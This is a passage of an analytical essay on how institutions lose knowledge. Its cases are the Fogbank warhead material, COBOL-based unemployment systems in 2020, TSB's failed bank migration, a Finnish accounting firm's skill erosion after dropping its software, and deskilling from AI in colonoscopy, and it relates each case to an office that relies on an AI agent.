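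In *Repairing Credibility* (2012), Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, and Christopher Henke describe how the weapons laboratories rebuilt confidence in their knowledge around computer simulation and smaller experiments after testing stopped. Their account suggests that an institution can lose one way of knowing and develop another that works well enough, a possibility the uninvention argument underplays. Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) also gives tacit knowledge a more modest role, as one of several things, along with materials and institutions, that would have to erode before disarmament became hard to reverse.

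Knowledge gained from simulations still needs to be checked, however. The United States paused nuclear testing for three years from 1958, and MacKenzie and Spinardi's older interviewees remembered that staff grew more confident in their simulations during the pause, especially as senior people left. One said that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left." After testing resumed, an underground explosion, rather than anyone's memory, showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated how ageing affected some weapons.

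### Fogbank

The best-known case of a forgotten manufacturing process involves Fogbank, the code name for a material used in the W76, a warhead for American submarine missiles. Its composition is secret, but the story of how the government lost and recovered the ability to make it is mostly public.

Workers made the original batches of Fogbank, a material used in the W76 nuclear warhead, in the 1970s and 1980s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*. In the early 1990s, when nobody was planning to refurbish the W76, the government decided to stop production and dismantle the plant. Godsberg notes in *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank* that the plant was closed partly because Fogbank is extremely hazardous. Many of the people who had set up production then retired. When the government later decided to extend the warhead's life, it needed new Fogbank. Congress's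 auditors found that the agency responsible, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had gone.

GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) reports that the NNSA rated Fogbank among the programme's highest risks and recognised that it lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities to make the material. The agency planned to build a new plant early enough to leave time to fix problems. Meanwhile, staff would try out the process in an existing pilot plant, and the agency would consider developing a substitute. But the new plant opened about a year late, staff didn't use the pilot plant as planned, and the agency left the substitute until a late stage.

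In March 2007 engineers found a tentative process, but the material had problems in its final tests, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*. That September the NNSA declared the project a "Code Blue" priority. It later said that successful production began in spring 2008. The agency had planned to have the first refurbished warhead ready in September 2007, but it was ready a year later. GAO put the cost of dealing with the Fogbank problems at $69 million, about 3% of the $2.1 billion that the NNSA estimated it had spent on extending the lives of its weapons from 2003 to 2008.

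The cause was that the new ingredients were too clean. According to the popular history site Historic Mysteries, the new plant used cleaning processes that didn't exist when the first makers worked, and these removed a substance that had left an impurity in the finished Fogbank. Fogbank needs that impurity. The first makers hadn't known this, and had got it right because their ingredients were dirtier. Once the new engineers understood what the impurity did, they could control quality better than their predecessors had. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* identifies the importance of the impurity as the lesson of "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", an article in a Los Alamos journal.

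Philip Coyle, a former deputy director of Livermore, told the Los Angeles Times that "we forgot how to make fogbank". The NNSA denied this in a statement included in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). The agency said that it had never lost the recipe, that any new plant would have had difficulties making such a complex material, and that the retirements had made those difficulties worse. It also said that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old.

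Other commentators blamed the managers. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *More Fog on FOGBANK* (2009) argued that poor planning and incompetence contributed at least as much to the trouble as any shortage of trained staff. Lewis (2009), in *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP*, agreed that the agency had managed production badly, and noted that a later delay in delivering the warheads was unrelated to Fogbank. Politics contributed to this disagreement. Some people were using Fogbank to argue for new warheads, and arms control advocates feared that talk of lost expertise would become an excuse to resume nuclear tests.

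The auditors' report largely supports the critics, since it concludes that the agency might have avoided the delay by following its own plan. But the agency needed the plan because it already lacked the knowledge, so bad management seems to explain why the loss was so expensive better than why it happened. The NNSA's denial may also be more accurate than it sounds. A team could have had the complete recipe, followed it exactly and still failed, because nobody had known to write down that the ingredients should be slightly impure.

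### Three ways to lose knowledge

The clerk, the British bomb team and the Fogbank engineers each illustrate a different loss.

Some knowledge is lost because the person who had it left without writing it down. This is the easiest loss to prevent, because someone can ask them before they go. *Transforming learning* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Los Alamos now does this routinely. Over the past eight years, a team there has made more than 100 recordings of staff explaining their work, many of them with people close to retirement. The recordings started too late to capture some of the knowledge. Ron Cosimi, a retired director of nuclear tests, says that in the testing years scientists were too busy to preserve what they knew, and "now a lot of it is gone". Asking also works only if the interviewer thinks of the right question or the expert realises that something is worth mentioning. A clerk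 who has saved every form twice for fifteen years may not think of that habit as knowledge.

The British team had a clear written account but too little practice to use it. More writing doesn't solve this problem. Los Alamos gives new members of one warhead team an organised set of materials, which it estimates saves each of them 55 hours of searching, but a physicist there says it takes 5 to 10 years to become truly productive in weapons design. A benefits office could lose knowledge in the same way if it had a good manual for entering claims by hand during a breakdown, but nobody had opened it since the agent arrived. An accounting firm had this kind of trouble when it stopped using software that had been doing a task for its staff.

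Practical skill can also stop mattering. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. Early on, a laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands" to get it to work. Now it can buy a machine, and few people would call that a disaster for biology. Somebody who thinks the worry about agents is overblown could likewise argue that people should never have had to know to save forms twice, and that an agent can now do it for them. The comparison works as long as the office can keep getting such an agent and can tell when it has gone wrong. The DNA machine has an advantage here because its makers understand the reaction, whereas the agent's makers may never have heard of the overnight job.

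The Fogbank engineers ran into a fact that nobody had known, and old software probably depends on many such facts. Suppose that the overnight job, which ignores claims saved only once, has also accidentally kept the agency from paying claims that staff started and then abandoned. No programmer intended this, and no clerk has noticed it. A new system that required only one save would start paying the abandoned claims, much as the new plant's better cleaning spoiled the Fogbank. Exit interviews would not have prevented this, but an equivalence test might if its test cases happened to include a few abandoned claims.

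### What an agent's logs could keep

An agent can record every screen it sees, every click it makes and every result, which is far more than any clerk would write down. How much this helps depends on which of these losses the office faces.

An agent's logs are a useful record of knowledge that people hold but haven't written down, but they usually leave out the reasons and cover only what has happened since the agent started work. An experienced clerk might remember what the system did the last time benefit rates changed in the middle of a month. If the logs begin after that change, the office would still benefit from interviewing the clerk.

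Reading logs can't replace practice, but logs could provide exercises. The office could have staff enter a hundred of last month's claims by hand in a test copy of the system, including the ones that gave the agent trouble. Los Alamos uses old records in its training in a broadly similar way. However, the exercises would take up staff time, which the agent was supposed to save.

For facts that nobody knows, logging more than seems necessary could be more useful than relying on what a person would think to write down. People record what they believe is important, and the first Fogbank makers had no reason to believe that a trace of dirt mattered. If an automatic system had recorded exactly how they prepared their ingredients, later engineers could have compared the two processes and might have found the difference much sooner.

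In the benefits office, the agent's log has two weaknesses as a source of this knowledge. First, it covers only the screens, while the processing that matters happens overnight in a program the agent never sees. Somebody would have to keep the overnight job's results and match them to the claims. Second, a reliable agent's records are less informative than those of a clerk who sometimes forgets a step. If the agent saves every claim twice, the log contains no claims saved once, so nobody can work out from it what the second save does.

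Lost knowledge is easier to recover for software than for a warhead. The Fogbank engineers had to experiment with a hazardous material in a plant that took years to build. The benefits office can run a few claims through a copy of its system, saving some once and some twice, and learn by the next morning what the second save does. But it needs a working copy and someone who suspects that the second save might matter.

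## What has dependence on COBOL cost, and why?

In the spring of 2020, millions of Americans lost their jobs within weeks, and Congress changed the rules for unemployment benefits. Many states had to handle both with decades-old COBOL programs, and their benefits offices had no time for careful experiments on a copy of the system. Economists can roughly estimate the cost of what followed, but it is much harder to say how much of that cost came from lost knowledge.

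### How the dependence built up

Every American state once ran its unemployment benefits on COBOL, according to *COBOLing Together UI Benefits* (Navarrete, 2026). In *COBOL Programmers are Back In Demand. Seriously*, published in Communications of the ACM, cybersecurity expert Joseph Steinberg says COBOL was for many years the most popular choice for business and financial software, and that the surviving mainframe systems work very well. He thinks an owner could reasonably have left such a system alone as late as January 2020.

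When a legislature alters a benefit, even a program that works has to change. Programmers can add to it or start again, and adding is nearly always cheaper that year. Wisconsin's benefits system had grown to about 8.6 million lines of code by 2020, after some fifty years of updates and extensions. Every addition has to fit with the earlier ones, so the next change takes more work. Replacing the program also gets harder, because the new one has more rules to reproduce.

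Meanwhile, the people who could make these changes were leaving. Steinberg says many colleges stopped teaching COBOL in the 1980s, and companies that hoped to retire their mainframes let their COBOL programmers go. Michigan Public (2020) reported that by April 2020 more COBOL programmers were retired than working in IT departments. My TechDecisions found that Rhode Island had three COBOL programmers and that before the pandemic Colorado had one full-time programmer on its system. Colorado was months away from moving off COBOL, so it may have kept its staff small partly on purpose. Many states' systems also had no documentation, so when the programmers weren't there, little was left to explain how the systems worked.

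COBOL is not especially hard to pick up. In a passage reprinted in Social Security News' *COBOL Isn’t The Problem* (2025), the historian Mar Hicks describes it as relatively self-documenting and quick to start learning, though slow to master. Hicks thinks programmers look down on COBOL partly because of these strengths, since code that outsiders can read makes its authors seem easier to replace. Derek Britton of Micro Focus, which sells mainframe products, says that retraining people who know Java in COBOL is fairly straightforward.

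If Hicks and Britton are right, teaching programmers COBOL is the easier part of fixing the shortage. Colleges have never taught which of Wisconsin's rules depend on one another, so a good Java programmer who learned COBOL would still have to find that out.

Nobody has a reliable total for how much COBOL is in use. New Jersey 101.5's *Remember COBOL?* attributes one popular figure, $3 trillion of transactions a day, to a 2019 blog from IBM, which sells the mainframes that many of these programs run on. Counts from individual owners are more useful. Increment's *It's COBOL all the way down* (2018) cites two. The Bank of New York Mellon reported 343 million lines in active use in 2012, in 112,500 programs, and the US Social Security Administration reported about 60 million in 2014. Both counts are old, and neither shows how well anyone understands the code.

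### New Jersey and Wisconsin in 2020

In early April 2020, New Jersey's governor, Phil Murphy, asked at a press conference for volunteers who knew COBOL. Unemployment claims had risen by 1,600% in the first week of the Covid-19 crisis, and the state's system was more than 40 years old. Murphy expected a later inquiry to ask "how did we get here where we literally needed COBOL programmers?"

When Wisconsin's benefits system rejects a claim, a person has to deal with it. The state had between 50,000 and 100,000 rejected claims in earlier years and more than 250,000 in 2020. The unit that handles them grew from 16 staff to 140. In June the state was still processing claims filed in March.

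The unit grew almost ninefold, while rejected claims rose by a factor of 2.5 to 5. Navarrete attributes the difference to more complicated claims. Congress had created new programmes, including one for previously ineligible gig workers and other self-employed people, and each rejected claim took longer to resolve. New staff are also slower than experienced ones, which may explain some of the unit's growth, but Wisconsin's figures don't show how much each factor contributed.

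An agent might have helped Wisconsin by entering routine claims around the clock. But the exceptions caused the strain, and the state would still have needed people who knew how to judge them. An office that had let those people go because its agent handled most claims would have been worse off than Wisconsin, which still had 16 of them.

The old systems affected the law as well as its administration. A senior adviser to the Speaker of the House told Navarrete that many of the policymakers who designed the 2020 relief package wanted to replace a larger share of each person's lost wages. They knew that reprogramming the state systems to do this would greatly delay the money. Congress instead added a flat $600 a week to everyone's benefits, and the median recipient received more than they had earned at their old job.

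### Putting a price on the delays

Navarrete, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, estimated the wider cost by comparing states. By 2020, 22 states had moved their benefits systems off COBOL and 28 had not. People waiting for benefits have less to spend, so if the COBOL states paid more slowly, spending there should have fallen further.

The spending data cover about 10% of American debit and credit card purchases. They show, for each state and day, how far spending was above or below its January 2020 level after adjusting for the season. Navarrete analysed February to December with a two-way fixed-effects model, which in simplified form is:

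Yᵢₜ = ψᵢ + φₜ + β(COBOLᵢ × Postₜ) + controls + εᵢₜ

Yᵢₜ is the change in card spending in state i on day t. The constant ψᵢ accounts for anything about state i that stayed the same throughout, and the constant φₜ accounts for whatever affected the whole country on day t. COBOLᵢ is 1 for the 28 COBOL states and 0 for the others, and Postₜ is 1 from 13 March, the date of the national emergency declaration. εᵢₜ is unexplained variation. β is the extra change in card spending in COBOL states, compared with the others, once the emergency began.

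In Navarrete's preferred estimate, spending fell by 2.8 percentage points more in the COBOL states. Spending in both groups of states reached its lowest point on 30 March, and a gap opened in early April, just after the first wave of claims. The gap was widest in the eleventh week, at 4.4 points, and was still 2.4 points at the end of the year.

The COBOL states also paid more slowly. In data that states report to the Department of Labor, the share of claimants waiting more than 70 days for their first payment rose by 2.1 percentage points more in COBOL states than elsewhere after the emergency began. For waits of at least five weeks, the difference was between 3.1 and 4.4 points.

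Navarrete estimates that the fall in spending reduced GDP by at least $40 billion in 2019 dollars, or about 0.3% of the COBOL states' output. The calculation applies the 2.8-point fall to the kinds of spending people normally put on cards in those 28 states from April to July 2020. Navarrete calls the estimate conservative because it leaves out the rest of the year and assumes no effect on other spending, such as housing and health care.

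"At least" is still too strong, because the 2.8-point estimate has a standard error of 1.3 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 5.4 points. The same calculation gives under $5 billion at the low end of that range and more than $75 billion at the high end. Navarrete also ran the analysis 1,000 times, each time giving the COBOL label to 28 random states, to see how often chance alone would produce such a large gap. The real result passed this test at the 10% level, a weaker standard than the usual 5%. The study is reasonable evidence that old systems did economic harm in 2020, but the size of the harm is very uncertain.

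### No sign of trouble beforehand

Before the pandemic, the COBOL states had slightly fewer long delays than the others. In both groups, fewer than 2.5% of claimants waited over 70 days in every month from January 2019 to February 2020. From July to October 2020, that share was at least 20% in both.

In 2019, these figures would have given a manager in a COBOL state no reason to replace anything. The old program had the same masking effect that Rohde describes for an AI model.

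Navarrete says old systems become a constraint when claims surge or the rules change a lot. An office may be able to handle a surge with more servers and staff, but a rule change requires someone who knows where to alter the program and what else the alteration will affect. Rule changes are therefore much more relevant to the worry about institutional knowledge. Both kinds of stress arrived in the same month in 2020, so the comparison between states can't show how much each contributed.

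Most of the long delays also had little to do with COBOL, since states with newer systems had them too. Between June and December 2020, an average of 18.7% of claimants across all states waited more than 70 days, and the COBOL states' extra 2.1 points are small by comparison.

### Was it COBOL, or the states that still used it?

States did not drop COBOL at random. Those that had modernised, such as Florida and North Carolina, tended to pay lower benefits in normal times, while California and New Jersey had kept their old systems. COBOL states also leaned Democratic, and Google's location data show that people there stayed at home more during the pandemic. Staying at home reduces spending whether or not a state uses COBOL.

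Navarrete's main answer is to control for each state's Republican vote share in the 2016 presidential election, as a stand-in for how cautious people were about Covid. The estimate changes as more controls go in:

| What the model takes into account | Extra fall in card spending in COBOL states |
|---|---|
| State and day constants only | 4.1 points |
| Also the 2016 Republican vote share | 2.8 points |
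| Also Covid cases and deaths | 2.8 points |
| Also five state characteristics, such as poverty and education | 2.6 points |
| Also the unemployment rate | 2.4 points |

Controlling for the vote share alone removes almost a third of the original gap. Because vote share is only a rough measure of caution, the remaining 2.8 points may still include some of caution's effect. When Navarrete also controlled for the governor's party, the estimates fell to between 2.1 and 2.6 points. The effect is still noticeable and barely changes with the remaining controls, but a better measure of how people behaved might shrink it further.

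Other checks are moderately reassuring. COBOL states received about as much as the others from three other relief programmes, so those don't explain the gap. The extra fall in spending was clearest among people with middle incomes, and there was no clear effect in the richest quarter, whose members were the least likely to lose their jobs, as one would expect if late benefits were the cause. But the poorest quarter showed no clear effect either, perhaps because the estimate for them is very imprecise.

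The result on delays is probably less certain than it looks. Navarrete calculated its margin of error by grouping the observations by month, although COBOL use varies by state. Grouping them by state, as in the spending analysis, would be more usual and might well give a wider margin.

Even if the whole effect is real, it is the effect of having an unmodernised system. Navarrete uses COBOL as a marker for one, and says that the 28 states may also have had clumsier websites, no mobile version or old mainframes. The study counts a state as a COBOL state whether or not it had experienced programmers and good documentation, so it can't isolate the cost of lost knowledge. A study would come closer if it compared COBOL states by how many experienced staff they had kept and how much those staff had written down, but nobody seems to have done one.

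### The case against blaming COBOL

Hicks and others argue that COBOL was blamed in 2020 for problems caused by newer websites and years of underfunding. The strongest evidence comes from New Jersey. Bill Hinshaw, who runs a network of veteran programmers called COBOL Cowboys, was in contact with the state early in the crisis and told Communications of the ACM that the mainframe processed every claim that reached it. The trouble was in the front end, the web pages where people file claims, whose designers had never expected so many users at once.

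Ad Hoc's *The problem might not be COBOL* (2020) reports that New Jersey ended up hiring no COBOL developers. It blames online forms that couldn't cope with demand, interfaces copied from paper documents, and separate systems that made people enter the same information again. Governing, a magazine about state and local government, carried a related suggestion that the state's system had run short of processing power or memory. Hinshaw's business depends on COBOL and Ad Hoc builds government websites, so each had something to gain from its diagnosis. But they agree, and New Jersey would presumably have hired some COBOL programmers if it had needed them as badly as Murphy thought.

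Florida also supports the objection, because moving to a newer language didn't give it a system that worked. Navarrete counts Florida among the states that had left COBOL, yet IT Jungle (2020) described auditors' warnings about its systems from 2015 onwards, including one in 2019 that its unemployment website was a mess.

The front end can't easily explain the slower payments, though. The Department of Labor's figures start counting only once a person has successfully filed a claim, so they leave out the hours or weeks people spent struggling with a website, and the COBOL states were slower even so. A bad website could still have contributed, for example by letting through more claims with mistakes, but something behind the website was probably slow too.

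Hinshaw's remark that the mainframe processed every claim is also consistent with Wisconsin's backlog. A mainframe finishes processing a claim when it returns a rejection code, but the claimant may then wait months for a person to look at it.

Underfunding is well documented. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported in 2013 that states had trouble modernising their benefits systems partly because they lacked money and partly because running old and new systems side by side was difficult. After the pandemic Congress offered the states up to $600 million for the work, but in 2023 it cut the amount to $200 million. Underfunding is also one cause of lost knowledge, because an agency that is short of money doesn't train a successor for its last COBOL programmer or pay anyone to document the code.

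### The federal government's list

Federal agencies have similar problems. The US government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT and cybersecurity, about 80% of it on running and maintaining existing systems. In July 2025 GAO identified 11 legacy systems as both critical and most in need of modernisation. These systems do jobs such as processing taxes and controlling dams. GAO kept their names secret to avoid giving hackers a list of targets.

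MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that the 11 systems were between 23 and 60 years old. Eight used outdated programming languages, four had unsupported hardware or software, and seven had known security weaknesses. Both of the Treasury's systems ran on COBOL and assembly language, which closely matches a processor's own instructions. GAO noted that fewer and fewer people have the skills to maintain them. Kevin Walsh, who worked on the review, said in GAO's *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025) that such systems cost more to maintain partly because the staff who understood them have often retired or left.

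These are the worst cases, so they are better evidence of how agencies behave when they know they have a serious problem than of what the typical federal system is like. GAO expected each agency to have a plan with milestones, a description of the work and a way of switching off the old system. Three of the 11 systems had complete plans, six had partial ones, and two had none. Walsh was particularly concerned about switching off the old system, because an agency that skips this step ends up maintaining two systems. A benefits office that adds an AI agent to its old form while slowly building a new form would have three things to maintain.

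Modernisation has been slow. GAO made a similar list of ten systems in 2019. By early 2025, agencies had finished modernising three of them, at the Small Business Administration, the Office of Personnel Management and the Department of Defense, according to FedScoop's *The GAO flagged 10 ‘critical’ legacy IT systems* (2025). The Department of Health and Human Services expected to need another decade for its system.

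GAO also asked Congress to make agencies write the missing plans, after waiting almost ten years for the White House budget office to do so. The *Legacy IT Reduction Act of 2026*, which three members of the House introduced that April, would require agencies to inventory their legacy systems and write plans to retire, update or modernise them, according to FedScoop's *House bill wants CIOs, agency heads to hit the gas* (2026). The inventories would show how many such systems there are, but neither they nor the plans would bring back the people who understood the systems.

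### TSB's failed migration

Organisations that put off replacing old systems often do so out of fear, and the British bank TSB shows why. TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds' computer systems. Its case illustrates the risks of moving a whole bank to new systems, whatever language the old programs use.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022), which explains why the regulator fined TSB, describes the bank's old Lloyds platform as stable and resilient. TSB could have stayed on it until 2024, but it wanted lower costs and more control. The Spanish bank Sabadell, which made a takeover bid for TSB in 2015, planned to move TSB to a version of its own platform by the end of 2017.

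TSB chose the date and planned backwards from it. It later acknowledged that the target had been "deliberately ambitious" and based on "very little information". When the work fell behind, TSB announced a new date almost a month before its board had approved a new plan. The work soon fell behind that plan too, and TSB departed from its own testing principles to keep to the schedule.

The new platform had two data centres, which were supposed to run together so that one could carry on if the other failed. TSB had planned to test them together under realistic load, but in the last few weeks it accepted a proposal from its supplier, a Sabadell subsidiary, to test only one. IT staff regarded this as a technical matter with no risk, so they didn't record the decision or take it to the committee that should have made it. The board then received a 972-page memo on whether the bank was ready, but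 the memo's summary of the tests didn't clearly show what TSB had left untested.

TSB moved most of its customers over a single weekend in April 2018 and could not return them to the Lloyds platform. The data arrived intact, and according to TSB (2019), every account transferred "to the penny". But the online, mobile and telephone services failed, and so did technology in the branches. The two data centres should have been identical, but some of their settings differed. Customers who couldn't log in telephoned or went to a branch instead, which overwhelmed the phone lines and branches as well.

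TSB did not get back to normal until December. It paid customers £32.7 million in redress, and the Bank of England announced that two regulators had fined the bank a total of £48.65 million.

This failure came from a lack of knowledge about the new system. Nobody in charge knew that the data centres differed, and the regulator found that TSB had no detailed design documents for them. The platform could not serve millions of people at once, much as New Jersey's website had failed under heavy demand. An equivalence test on the accounts would still have passed, because the balances were right. Even a team that understood the old Lloyds systems perfectly could have made the same mistakes.

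A more gradual move might have limited the damage. TSB had moved some services early, including cash machines and card payments, and had run a pilot with more than 1,600 employees, but most customers still moved together. Computer Weekly describes another financial company that migrated with IBM's help. The team ran several trial moves, reversed them and fixed what had gone wrong. The company then opened the new platform to staff, then to selected groups of customers, and finally to everyone else. A benefits office could likewise move one type of claim at a time and keep the old system running until the new one had been through a busy month.

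### A migration that worked

The 22 states that had left COBOL by 2020 show that replacement is possible, though Florida's example shows that the result can be poor. A newspaper delivery system is a better-documented success. *COBOL to Java and Newspapers Still Get Delivered* (2018) describes how a team moved it from a COBOL mainframe application to Java to cut its running costs and make it easier to connect to newer software.

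The team wanted the new system to do exactly what the old one did. Testing for this was the most troublesome part of the project, but they achieved it. When they wrote their account, the Java version had been running for eight months and readers were still getting their newspapers. An organisation can evidently move off COBOL without first recovering all the reasons behind the old code, as long as it can compare what the two programs do.

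However, after the move the team still found it hard to develop new features, pass on knowledge of the business and recruit engineers for the new system. Peter Naur's account of programs as theories would predict much of this. Programmers can make a new program's outputs match the old one's without learning why the business works as it does. A benefits agency that converted its code in the same way would no longer need COBOL programmers, but its new Java program would still ignore claims saved only once, and its staff might still not know why.

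## Do office workers forget a task once software does it?

The newspaper engineers could check their new program's outputs against the old one's. In 2015 a Finnish accounting firm dropped a program it had relied on for so long that its accountants could no longer say everything the program did. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes what happened next, and *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), by the same researchers, gives a fuller account.

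### An accounting firm drops its software

The firm has almost 1,000 staff and keeps the books for other companies, including energy companies with a lot of equipment. The program handled fixed-asset accounting, which tracks the value of buildings, vehicles and machines as they age. Finnish accounting and tax rules can treat the same machine differently. Suppose a client buys a machine for €10,000 and in the first year writes off €1,000 in its accounts but €2,500 for tax. An accountant has to record the €1,500 difference, allocate it to that machine and carry it forward. If nobody does, the mismatch can grow for years and become very hard to trace.

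The program did all this from a few entries. It also produced a completed copy of the tax form and answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. Its vendor updated it whenever the law changed. The firm used it for seven years according to the 2023 paper, or over a decade according to the 2018 one.

Managers then decided to run everything on one general accounting system, which had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants went back to spreadsheets. They had told managers what they wanted from the new system, but managers didn't act on the requests. The accountants couldn't have given a complete list anyway. "You do not always realize what the old system did automatically," one of them said. What managers called a "luxury feature" and left out turned out to be the function that allocated the differences between accounting and tax.

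Nobody did the allocation by hand, because the accountants didn't know it needed doing. The 2023 paper reports that the tax office and clients began asking about mismatched balance sheets some months after the switch. In the 2018 paper, one accountant recalled noticing after a year, and the researchers wrote that two years of allocations were missing. By any of these accounts, the firm produced wrong figures for months without realising it. The one accountant whose job was to keep up with the fixed-asset rules had already left, soon after the decision, which they disliked.

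### How the accountants recovered

The accountants could still open old client records in the discontinued program. They copied its finished tax reports into spreadsheets and worked backwards to find out how it had calculated each figure, which solved some of the simpler cases. They also read the program's manual and the tax rules, asked colleagues in other departments, and wrote their own manuals. The firm ran workshops on example cases and sent the accountants on Chamber of Commerce courses, this time making attendance compulsory. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving.

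The firm hired consultants from the program's vendor to help repair the missing allocations. The consultants traced the differences with a spreadsheet model and produced correct tax reports. According to one accountant, the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

If the vendor had also lacked the knowledge, the firm would probably still have recovered, but more slowly and perhaps with a tax penalty. The director of the accounting unit knew fixed-asset work well, and other firms still did the same work under the same law. An official at the national association of accounting firms told the researchers that every accountant should in principle be able to handle depreciation.

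A benefits office couldn't count on the same outside help. No Chamber of Commerce course explains why one agency's form has to be saved twice. The AI agent's vendor might not know either because, unlike the Finnish program's developers, it may never have learned the rule the agent follows. The office could still work backwards from old claims, as the accountants did, but it would have nobody to ask about the harder cases.

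Relying on a vendor has a drawback even when the vendor is knowledgeable. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues point out that a firm whose own skills have eroded needs the vendor more than before, and so loses bargaining power.

### How trust became lost skill

The accountants stayed in their jobs and were legally responsible for the tax reports, but they still lost much of their ability to prepare them. To explain this, the researchers drew a diagram of feedback loops adapted from "shifting the burden", a pattern in management theory. The usual example is a tired person who drinks coffee instead of sleeping more. Coffee works at once, so the person keeps drinking it and never deals with the lack of sleep.

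For the accountants, the burden was a slow and complicated task. They could lighten it by doing it attentively until they became good at it, which takes years, or by handing it to the program, which helped immediately. Either way the burden shrinks, so the researchers call these balancing loops. The trouble comes from a reinforcing loop, which feeds itself:

1. The accountants rely on the program, and it works.
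2. Because nothing goes wrong, they become complacent.
3. They pay less attention to the task.
4. Their skill declines.
5. The task would now be harder to do by hand, so they have more reason to rely on the program.

The accountants' attention weakened in three ways. They stopped following how the program reached its figures. They also stopped maintaining their competence. One of them, called Amy in the study, often tuned out during training on new tax rules because the vendor would build the changes into the program. Finally, they stopped checking reports before sending them to the tax office. When the tax office had questions, an accountant called Mary pasted in the answers the program supplied.

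Management was part of a second reinforcing loop. The program freed time for other work and the firm did well, so managers saw no reason to insist on training. They required only one accountant to attend outside courses. They only encouraged the others to go, and nobody assessed those accountants' skills. After the switch, the director asked an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from, and learned only that they came from the old program's report.

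The program could also explain its calculations at the press of a key, but the accountants rarely pressed it. The researchers think the feature may even have increased the accountants' reliance on the program by reassuring them that an explanation was available. People in an office that keeps an agent's notes and logs could feel the same reassurance even if nobody reads them.

The diagram describes this firm well, as expected, because the researchers built it from interviews there. They also showed it to other accountants, who found it relevant to their work. This gives the diagram some support, but doesn't establish how strong each link is or how long the process takes.

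### Forgetting and never learning

One of the accountants, Sue, had done fixed-asset work by hand before the program arrived, and her skill faded as she used the program. Another, Amy, had not done the work by hand before, and using the program kept her from developing much skill.

The difference matters for recovery, because Sue was relearning something while Amy was learning it for the first time. It also affects when a firm loses knowledge. After automating a task, the firm can rely for years on people like Sue, but its knowledge disappears as they retire and people like Amy take over, even if no individual forgets anything.

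Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had predicted this three decades earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She was writing about people who supervise automated industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She was concerned that the first supervisors of an automated plant, who had once run it by hand, were "riding on their skills", and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills.

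Bainbridge gave several reasons. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator may lose them after years of watching a machine. People retrieve knowledge easily only if they use it often. They also learn how a plant works by trying things and seeing the results, and classroom teaching without practice doesn't replace this. Amy's training sessions on rules she never applied are a fair example.

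Automation, ironically, leaves people with the hardest part of the job. An operator who has had no chance to practise for a long time has to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. The Finnish program fits this well, because its reliability made the accountants stop paying attention. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of three fields that depend on technology, found that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

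Office workers have more time to respond to a problem than chemical plant operators do. Bainbridge's operators might have minutes or seconds to act, while the accountants had months to read the tax rules and call a consultant. But operators can usually tell when a plant is out of control, whereas nothing drew attention to the missing allocations.

### How much one firm can show

The 2018 paper is based on 18 interviews with 16 people, only three of whom had worked with both the old system and the new one. By 2023 the researchers had 25 interviews and counted four employees who had experienced the loss themselves. All four described it from memory, and nobody had tested their skills before the program arrived or while they were using it. The researchers also came across the case by chance, during a broader study of automation in accounting. They would have had no reason to follow up on a firm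 that had dropped similar software without trouble, so we can't judge from this case how common the problem is.

As with Fogbank, some of the damage came from poor management rather than forgetting. Managers ignored the accountants' requests and removed a function without finding out what it was for. Checking the new program against a complete list of what the old one did might have prevented the worst mistake, even if the accountants had been just as rusty.

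Earlier research was divided. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite a study by Sayed that found no loss of skill among staff using enterprise resource planning systems, which companies use to run accounts, orders and stock. They also cite work by Orellana suggesting that people come to know less about the task but more about the software, and can perform well with that knowledge.

Their explanation for the disagreement is that skill loss is often hidden, or "latent", as long as the software keeps running. The Finnish accountants would have looked competent in 2014. This explanation is plausible but hard to disprove, because workers in any office that seems fine could have lost skills. The obvious test is to take the software away and measure how people perform. Researchers have rarely done this over long periods in office work, but they have in medicine.

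### Colonoscopies with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. Four Polish clinics introduced one of these tools in late 2021 as part of a trial. They used it only on some days, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

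In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the drop. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex barely changed the result.

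The patients may have differed in other ways, though. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed clinics to take more people from their waiting lists. The clinics did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and busier doctors may have searched less carefully. The researchers acknowledge that this could have affected their result.

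The examinations with AI give a further reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, lower than their unaided rate before AI arrived, even though AI had raised detection by about 8 points in a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials may have exaggerated the benefit because doctors in the comparison groups had themselves lost skill through using AI. But if the patients examined after AI arrived had fewer adenomas, detection rates with and without AI would both be lower regardless of skill.

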